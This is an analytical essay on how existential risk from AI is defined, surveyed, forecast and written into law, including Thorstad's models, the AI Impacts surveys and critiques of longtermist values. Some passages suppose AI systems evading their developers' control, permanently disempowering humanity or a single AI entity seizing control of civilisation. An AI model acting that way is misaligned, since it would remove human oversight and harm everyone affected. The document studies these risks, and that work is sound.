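They propose replacing the focus on existential risk with a focus on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. With S at 80% and F at 10%, this threshold is equivalent to a change in existential risk of 0.08 percentage points. The definition depends on the size of an effect instead of its kind, so it avoids arguments about whether a dictatorship counts as a catastrophe. A funder would still have to estimate very small effects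 on a very uncertain total.

### Risk that continues

Both sides of the maxipok dispute usually expect a surviving civilisation to have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that this expectation is hard to reconcile with high estimates of existential risk. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out in a later century even if it is saved in this one.

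His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of future centuries is then (1 − r) / r, which is four if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a project reduces this century's risk from 20% to 19% and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries in total, this one and four more. The project raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81%, so the expected future rises from 4.00 to 4.05 centuries, a gain of five years. If risk instead ended after this century and a million centuries followed, the same project would add about 10,000 expected centuries.

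Pessimism about risk therefore weakens the case for reducing it, as long as the pessimism covers later centuries too. Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions strengthen the case. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. In the original model, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century would add only five-ninths of the present century's value.

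The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a low level. The table gives Thorstad's figures for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Values are given as multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
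| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and might do better to enjoy the time left.

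Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall rapidly. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how that would reduce risk so sharply. Greater international unity might help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting any one of them with the rest of the world would multiply the number of people who matter to its decisions by at most 20, which Thorstad considers far too little to produce such a fall.

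Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed economic argument. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally would spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But the model assumes that consumption creates the danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also add to the danger, because a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards Earth. And societies may not allocate their resources optimally, because each country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

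Continuing risk also reduces the value of lasting improvements. At a constant 20% risk per century, making every future century 1% better is worth 0.04 centuries, compared with 0.05 for the one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk. If risk ends after this century and a million centuries follow, the values are about 8,000 and 10,000 centuries. The ratio is the same in both cases, so Thorstad's objection gives little reason to favor either survival or flourishing over the other.

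Thorstad leaves to other work the possibility that advanced AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. That would make the 2013 argument about superintelligence important again. Such an entity could also lock in humanity's values. Suppose it ended all risk for a million centuries but made each worth only a tenth of the present one. That future would be worth 100,000 present centuries, compared with four if the 20% risk continued. A pessimist who maximises expected value should accept it, even though it might count as an existential catastrophe if the term is defined by the loss of the best possible future.

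## Putting the terms into surveys, forecasts, statements and laws

The most quoted estimates of existential risk from AI come from a question that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers since 2022. The question doesn't use the term "existential risk" and asks instead about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Shortening this to "extinction" changes the question, because it leaves out disempowerment.

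### The AI Impacts surveys

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would not be especially likely to respond. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing the outcome. The second replaced this cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

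Nearly everyone also answered a question about long-run outcomes. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last column of the table uses figures from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
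|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The question about control is narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The outcome it describes therefore can't be more probable, yet the median answer was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual respondent was inconsistent, but the two groups' medians contradict each other.

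The medians differ partly because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. For the general question 47% did so, and for the narrower one 51%.

The means still differ by about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Some of the AI researchers may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow from it. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

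The question on long-run outcomes has the opposite problem. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction, and the question assumes that very capable AI exists, so the answers should usually be at least as high as those to the first question. The mean was only 9%, probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the extremes.

AI Impacts collected its next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 respondents left after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%. Researchers seem somewhat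 more worried than before, but the median doubled mostly because respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%.

The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys.

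### What the wording includes

The AI Impacts wording is wider than definitions of existential catastrophe as extinction and narrower than those based on lost potential. It includes permanent disempowerment, but only if that is about as severe as extinction, so a comfortable life without influence might not count. It may also exclude a dictator who ruled the world through AI, because he belongs to "the human species" and would not obviously have disempowered it. If happy AI successors replaced us, the human species would be extinct, although neither Greaves nor Bostrom would call the event an extinction.

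Two respondents with the same beliefs could therefore give different answers. And nobody can tell whether a reply of 10% means 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed the question. There is good evidence that framing matters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the economist Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave far lower estimates.

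AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, which may protect them somewhat. AI Impacts also reports that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against the suspicion that activists drove the result. But people without a settled view of a remote danger could still be picking a small round number, and 5% is one of the smallest that comes to mind.

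### Counting deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, avoided evaluative words in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Experts made forecasts alongside superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions.

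Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities that the tournament's participants gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', though the groups were small and the two intervals only just overlap. Everyone answered the same question with the same threshold, so differing definitions can't explain the gap. The participants argued for months, but their forecasts barely converged.

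For a catastrophe caused by AI, the tournament's report gave median forecasts of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Comparing medians is inexact, but these figures suggest that both groups thought roughly one such catastrophe in four or five would end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why extinction is so much harder to bring about than catastrophe. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to show both how it would begin and why intervention and adaptation would fail everywhere.

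A count of deaths is easy to check, but it classifies some cases badly. Under the tournament's definitions, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe even if civilisation recovered completely. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. The prehistoric Toba eruption could count as an extinction if it left only about 1,000 breeding pairs, even though their descendants now number over eight billion.

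The institute used the 10% threshold again in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other researchers set the threshold much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A single bad hurricane can cause that much financial loss. The 272 experts surveyed rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual.

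That 10% and the AI Impacts median of 10% are estimates for outcomes of very different severity, so the matching numbers don't show that the two groups of experts agree. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many people as a million, and the AI Impacts question is about something even worse.

### The same question for different people

Two surveys have asked other groups the AI Impacts question with little or no change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Among researchers in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

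The organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced considerably in the meantime. But the mean answers to the three AI Impacts wordings differed by at most five percentage points, whereas the gap here is 34 points. The most likely explanation for the bulk of this gap is that people who are worried about AI tend to go to events about it.

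*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 241 AI models from 33 developers that used the original question. The models' median answer matches the figure from the AI Impacts survey published in 2026, but the match is weak support for that figure because the models may have learned it from reports about the earlier surveys.

Interview samples are even more selective. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade says the group is not representative, because it used its own contacts and most of those who agreed had something to say.

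### When AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI have an additional difficulty because forecasters are often predicting different events. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists several definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions use economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. A company could earn those profits from a popular product that did not replace any profession.

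The table compares forecasts by the event they describe. Each date is the one by which the forecasters, taken together, see an even chance.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a simple conversation test, a language test and a school maths test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
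| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

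The dates from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, come from a July 2026 copy of its question list. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The AI Impacts dates are those Portfolio reports from the December 2024 survey.

The institute's dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100, which its experts gave a median chance of 80%. Under that assumption, the even-odds date is 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their even-odds date without the assumption would be later than 2050. Quoting "2050" beside Metaculus's "2032" therefore understates the disagreement.

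The two forecasts differ by more than 17 years, and it is hard to say how much of that gap comes from their definitions. One definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every office job, while the other requires it to pass some examinations and assemble a model car. The forecasts also come from different forecasters and treat "never" differently.

Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative. Similar crowds answer Metaculus's two questions, and their forecast for the harder definition is about four years later. The institute asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and their dates are three years apart. AI Impacts gave its two definitions to random halves or thirds of one population, yet the resulting dates were 56 years apart.

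 In 2023, when 1,714 respondents dated the first event and 774 the second, the gap was 69 years.

That result is odd because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific occupations first may make full automation seem further away.

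Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition is the same. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by a certain year. In 2023 the first group's answers put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away.

The wording of a question about AGI dates can affect forecasts far more than whether the forecasters are experts or superforecasters. On extinction, the tournament's two groups differed eightfold on identical wording, while answers to the different AI Impacts wordings differed at most twofold.

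Under a loose enough definition, some researchers treat AGI as something that already exists rather than a forecast. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, and 22.3% of those asked said it already existed.

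How a forecast is resolved can also change its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so it asks for a prediction about opinion. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, noticed a similar problem with a question about rapid AI progress. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match, but the institute had reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Someone could be certain that exactly 23% would choose that scenario and still think it had almost no chance of being the closest match. The institute corrected the report.

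### The 2023 statement on extinction

Unlike a survey, a public statement needs wording that every signatory can accept. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI academics and company executives signed it.

The center said at the time that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a short statement could open discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. These reasons explain why the statement is short, but not fully why it mentions only extinction. The word suits the statement's purpose because it needs no explanation, as Cotton-Barratt and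 Ord had observed, and because signatories don't have to agree on which futures would be bad even if humanity survived.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can sign the sentence alongside someone who puts it at 50%, and neither has to name a cause or a date. The sentence also doesn't mention permanent dictatorship or disempowerment, so a signature doesn't show what a person thinks about either. Supporters of the 2025 appeal against superintelligence went further by endorsing a prohibition, so they have a stronger reason to care how the organisers define the term.

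### Existential and catastrophic risk in law

US federal law has defined existential risk since December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and requires officials to assess both.

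The federal definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. Under the act, a permanent world dictatorship is not an existential risk, though it would probably be a global catastrophic risk. This matters little for an assessment, because "global catastrophic risk" covers most of what "existential risk" leaves out.

State laws on AI use much smaller numbers. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" from their most advanced models. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

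- expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same dollar amount for damage.

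| Where the definition comes from | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic outcome | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses |
| Persuasion tournament | Catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years |
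| Persuasion tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
| US federal law | Existential risk | Human extinction, with no number |

A court can count 50 victims, but it could hardly decide whether humanity had lost most of its potential. A low threshold also suits a law meant to work before the worst happens, because a model that could help kill billions with a virus could also help kill more than 50 people. California can regulate such a model without settling how likely extinction is.

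SB 53's requirement of a single incident is more restrictive than its threshold of 50 victims. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, damage builds up across many systems for years, and gradual disempowerment might not involve an incident. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 while contributing to either. Lowering the threshold to five victims would not change this, because the law counts victims of incidents, and a lasting loss of influence need not involve any such victims.

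### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also worry about putting existential risk into surveys and statements. According to Scientific American, they think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and damage to privacy and labour rights.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured the participants' concerns.

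Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had read. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also seem to hold both concerns. In 2023, 86% of those asked said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

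This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. Reading a few headlines in an online survey is different from seeing years of coverage, and a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose a subject even if its members care about several. The experiments did not measure how legislators or funders divide their time and money.

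### A checklist for wording a question

1. Name one outcome per question, because nobody can split a combined answer afterwards.
2. Say how to classify the awkward cases, especially a human dictator who relies on AI, prosperous people without influence, and AI successors.
3. Decide whether to name a cause. If a narrower question gets a higher answer than the general one, report both.
4. Give a deadline, and keep any assumption attached to the result. "2050, if before 2100" should never become "2050".
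5. Say who will decide whether the event has happened. If the question is about what a panel will say, the result should say so too.
6. Vary the format at random, for example by giving half the respondents some odds of familiar dangers for comparison.
7. Let people decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 researchers and experts, in which one group said that too little is known for an estimate. Forcing them to answer would have produced numbers they did not believe.
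8. Publish the mean and the share above a few thresholds alongside the median, and describe who answered.

A researcher could use these rules to replace the AI Impacts question with three, each asking for a probability by the end of 2100:

- Fewer than 5,000 humans are alive, and this would not have happened without advanced AI.
- At least 5,000 humans are alive, but AI systems control the world's governments and economy and people have no realistic way to take control back.
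- At least 5,000 humans are alive, and a human regime that depends on AI rules the world with no realistic prospect of losing power.

Suppose someone answers 3% for extinction, 5% for disempowerment and 2% for permanent dictatorship. A reader who cares only about extinction can use the 3%. One who follows the AI Impacts wording can use up to 8%, depending on how severe the disempowerment would be, and one who also counts permanent dictatorship can use 10%. Respondents must still judge what "no realistic" means, so the question should include an example that qualifies and one that does not, such as a parliament that could no longer switch the systems off and one that still could.

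## The objection that the definitions assume contested values

Most definitions of existential catastrophe mention value or potential as well as survival. A forecaster can count survivors without deciding what a good future would contain, but critics argue that the terms "value" and "potential" assume a particular philosophy. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes the most detailed case. Both worked in the field when they posted the first version in December 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

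A contested value might be part of the definition of existential risk, or only part of the argument for giving that risk priority. Someone can agree that an event would be an existential catastrophe and still prefer to spend money on fighting malaria.

### How "potential" brings in values

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with two other beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the limits of human biology, such as much longer lives or enhanced minds. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so for them an additional happy person makes the world better. Cremer and Kemp say that not every publication that draws on this outlook explicitly supports all of it, but that the most widely read ones share its vision of the future. They describe its reasoning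 in three steps:

1. A technologically advanced future could contain an enormous number of happy beings, some with better lives than any human can have.
2. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.
3. Preventing such a failure is an overwhelming duty, which may justify exceptional measures.

Bostrom openly measures potential by technological maturity. Ord leaves "potential" undefined, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave "value" undefined. Cremer and Kemp doubt that leaving these terms undefined makes the definitions neutral. The last chapter of *The Precipice* discusses settling space at length, and Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecoverable collapse. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why such a life would be a catastrophe.

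Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level and then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what future to aim for. They argue that people need some idea of what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone can see that burning down a library destroys something valuable without having read most of the books. Cremer and Kemp concede that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options, and that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction.

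The objection is stronger when protecting some options means giving up others. A transhumanist may think slower technological progress is dangerous, while someone else may think the same of faster progress. Even managing COVID-19 involved governments in disputes over how much freedom to give up for safety. So humanity cannot postpone every choice between values until it is safe, because some of those choices determine how it becomes safe.

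Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's open commitment in one respect, because readers can more easily reject a value they can see. They also complain that none of the definitions specifies how large or how probable a loss must be, which makes assessments hard to replicate. Greaves's 90% threshold would fix much of this vagueness, but it would not help resolve the separate dispute over values.

### A small and uniform field

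Unstated assumptions do less harm when colleagues disagree, because somebody is likely to notice them. Cremer and Kemp point out that most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors provide much of the funding. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the community as overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and add that they both partly fit that description.

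Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's values are unusual, citing a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. Total utilitarians are a small share of consequentialists. The figure is good evidence that few philosophers share the whole outlook, but we can infer little from it about how many could accept the definitions. A philosopher who rejects utilitarianism can still think that a permanent world dictatorship would destroy humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that an unrepresentative view can be correct.

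Cremer and Kemp's practical worry is "response risk", the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will cause one. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, as a defence against technologies that would let small groups destroy civilisation. An authoritarian government could use such a system for other purposes. Cremer and Kemp also criticise Ord for recommending research on safe AGI instead of ways to delay or stop AGI.

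The criticism about delay applies less well now that people who fear extinction from AI have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence and campaigned for a prohibition. The same fear can evidently support building AGI carefully or not building it at all, so the choice does not follow from the definition. It depends more on whether people think a halt could work.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four:

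- extinction ethics, about how good or bad human extinction would be
- existential ethics, about how good or bad different forms of society are, now and in the far future
- catastrophic risk, about the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes
- extinction risk, about what could make humanity die out, and how probable that is

Scientists could then study the two kinds of risk without first settling the ethical questions. Confusing them already misleads the public. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

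Cremer and Kemp also propose democratic reforms, with researchers from more varied backgrounds and with more varied values, and assemblies of ordinary citizens that approve policies before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better and that voters are unlikely to accept plans that sacrifice them for a distant utopia. But only living people can vote, so giving voters the final word also favors one view of how much future people count, and an assembly might not reject space settlement.

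### Three waves and their values

The definitions came from more than one outlook. Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three waves, which overlap and share some researchers.

| Wave | Typical definition | Values behind it | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential (Bostrom) | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Trace each danger from cause to catastrophe |
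| Second, after 2009 | Loss of a large fraction of expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Effective altruism and longtermism | Estimate probabilities and maximise expected value |
| Third, recent | No single one; often "human extinction", "civilisation collapse" or the death of a tenth of humanity | Several, often centred on harm to living people | Study how weaknesses in connected systems turn shocks into disasters |

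The evidence for the first row is strong. A former transhumanist told Mindplex that existential risk originally meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". Bostrom's 2002 definition does not mention posthumans, but three of the four classes of risk he listed with it do. He defined "crunches", for example, as outcomes in which humanity survives but can never develop into posthumanity.

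Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them are utilitarians, but Beard and Torres say that the second wave had no prior commitment to transhumanism. The second wave's definition does not mention technology, and people can include art, scientific knowledge or the prevention of suffering in the calculation, depending on what they value. Beard and Torres think the change of definition helped draw attention to "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They say that a technologically mature civilisation with more misery than happiness would apparently have been acceptable under Bostrom's approach. This criticism seems unfair, because his class of flawed realisations could include such a civilisation.

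Third-wave writers introduced a different reason for caring about existential risk. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner, distinguishes the harm of going extinct, which falls on living people, from the loss of value from being extinct. If only the harm to living people matters, the distinction between existential and lesser catastrophes nearly disappears. A disaster that kills 99% of eight billion people causes 7.92 billion deaths, and one that kills everybody causes 80 million more. To a longtermist, the second disaster is vastly worse, as long as the survivors of the first could rebuild.

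Kuhlemann also thinks that researchers favour "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. The "unsexy" risks she thinks they neglect build up slowly, like the harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and include soil erosion, loss of fresh water and overpopulation. Whether the world is overpopulated is contested and depends partly on values, so replacing the first wave's outlook does not produce a neutral list of dangers.

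*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, similarly criticises Bostrom for requiring such severity that disasters causing mass suffering do not count as existential if humanity survives them. That is a fair objection to ignoring such disasters, but a separate term such as "global catastrophe" can cover them without changing what "existential" means.

### Torres, Gebru and the origins of AGI

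In the 2015 paper on defining existential risk, published under the name Phil Torres, Émile P. Torres had already questioned the word "potential", arguing that no fact could settle what it means. A transhumanist might measure potential by progress towards posthumanity. An anarcho-primitivist might say that humanity will reach its full potential when it returns to hunting and gathering. Others would measure it by happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than by economic output.

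The objection succeeds against anyone who presents "potential" as a purely factual term. The concept can still be useful, because people who disagree about the best future can agree that a particular event would rule out all the futures they favor. Torres's replacement definition also relies on values, since it depends openly on which populations we care about.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru raised a broader objection. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In their view, the movement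 to build AGI still holds discriminatory attitudes from that tradition, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it avoid accountability.

An idea's origins are a reason to check it for inherited prejudice, especially when someone claims that enhanced beings would have more valuable lives than ours. But those origins can't show what a definition means today. For example, someone who opposes all eugenics can consistently call a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

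Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy. Torres criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for preferring the torture of one person to specks of dust in the eyes of an unimaginable number of people. Moral philosophers of every school use repugnant cases like this to test principles. The reply is convincing about the thought experiments, but it does not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection to researchers giving governments advice that rests on such reasoning.

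Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. This recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics. Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), also draws attention to AGI's "undefined" applications. Engineers can use known cases to test a system that reads X-rays, but they have no complete list of tests for a system meant to do any task.

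Values affect the definition of AGI as well. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work", for instance, gives weight to work that employers pay for and little to unpaid work such as caring for a sick relative. The phrase "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a similar choice about which domains matter.

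### AlgorithmWatch's advice

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, has set out advice on how to treat long-term risks from AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take such risks seriously and accept that future people matter, but they reject what they call the intellectual apparatus around that claim and identify three weaknesses in it.

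One criticism concerns technological determinism. If people assume AGI is bound to arrive, they ask only how to make it safe, and citizens lose the chance to decide whether they want it. Another concerns false precision. A researcher who multiplies a guessed probability by a huge number of future people gets an answer that looks like a measurement. Critics also describe an "illusion of neutrality", in which extinction seems to be everyone's concern, while dignity and justice are left out because nobody can put a comparable number on them.

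Only the last of these directly affects how to define existential catastrophe. Many people think rights limit what anyone may do, however large the benefits elsewhere. Loi and colleagues add that moral worth in Kant's sense, which belongs to each person as an end in themselves, is not a quantity that grows with the population. Someone with that view cannot honestly supply the numbers that an expected-value definition requires. They could still use a definition that names outcomes, and count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe because it would deny everyone's autonomy.

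Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists undervalue long causal chains when setting priorities. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could weaken international cooperation and leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They acknowledge that this suspected bias needs empirical research. If the chain is as plausible as they believe, longtermists' own goals give them a reason to protect human rights.

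Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies, because safety research lets a company look responsible without threatening its profits. This argument is more plausible for voluntary research than for a ban on superintelligence, which would end some companies' main project. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. That does not settle the dispute, because Loi and colleagues are worried about where money and political attention go. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research.

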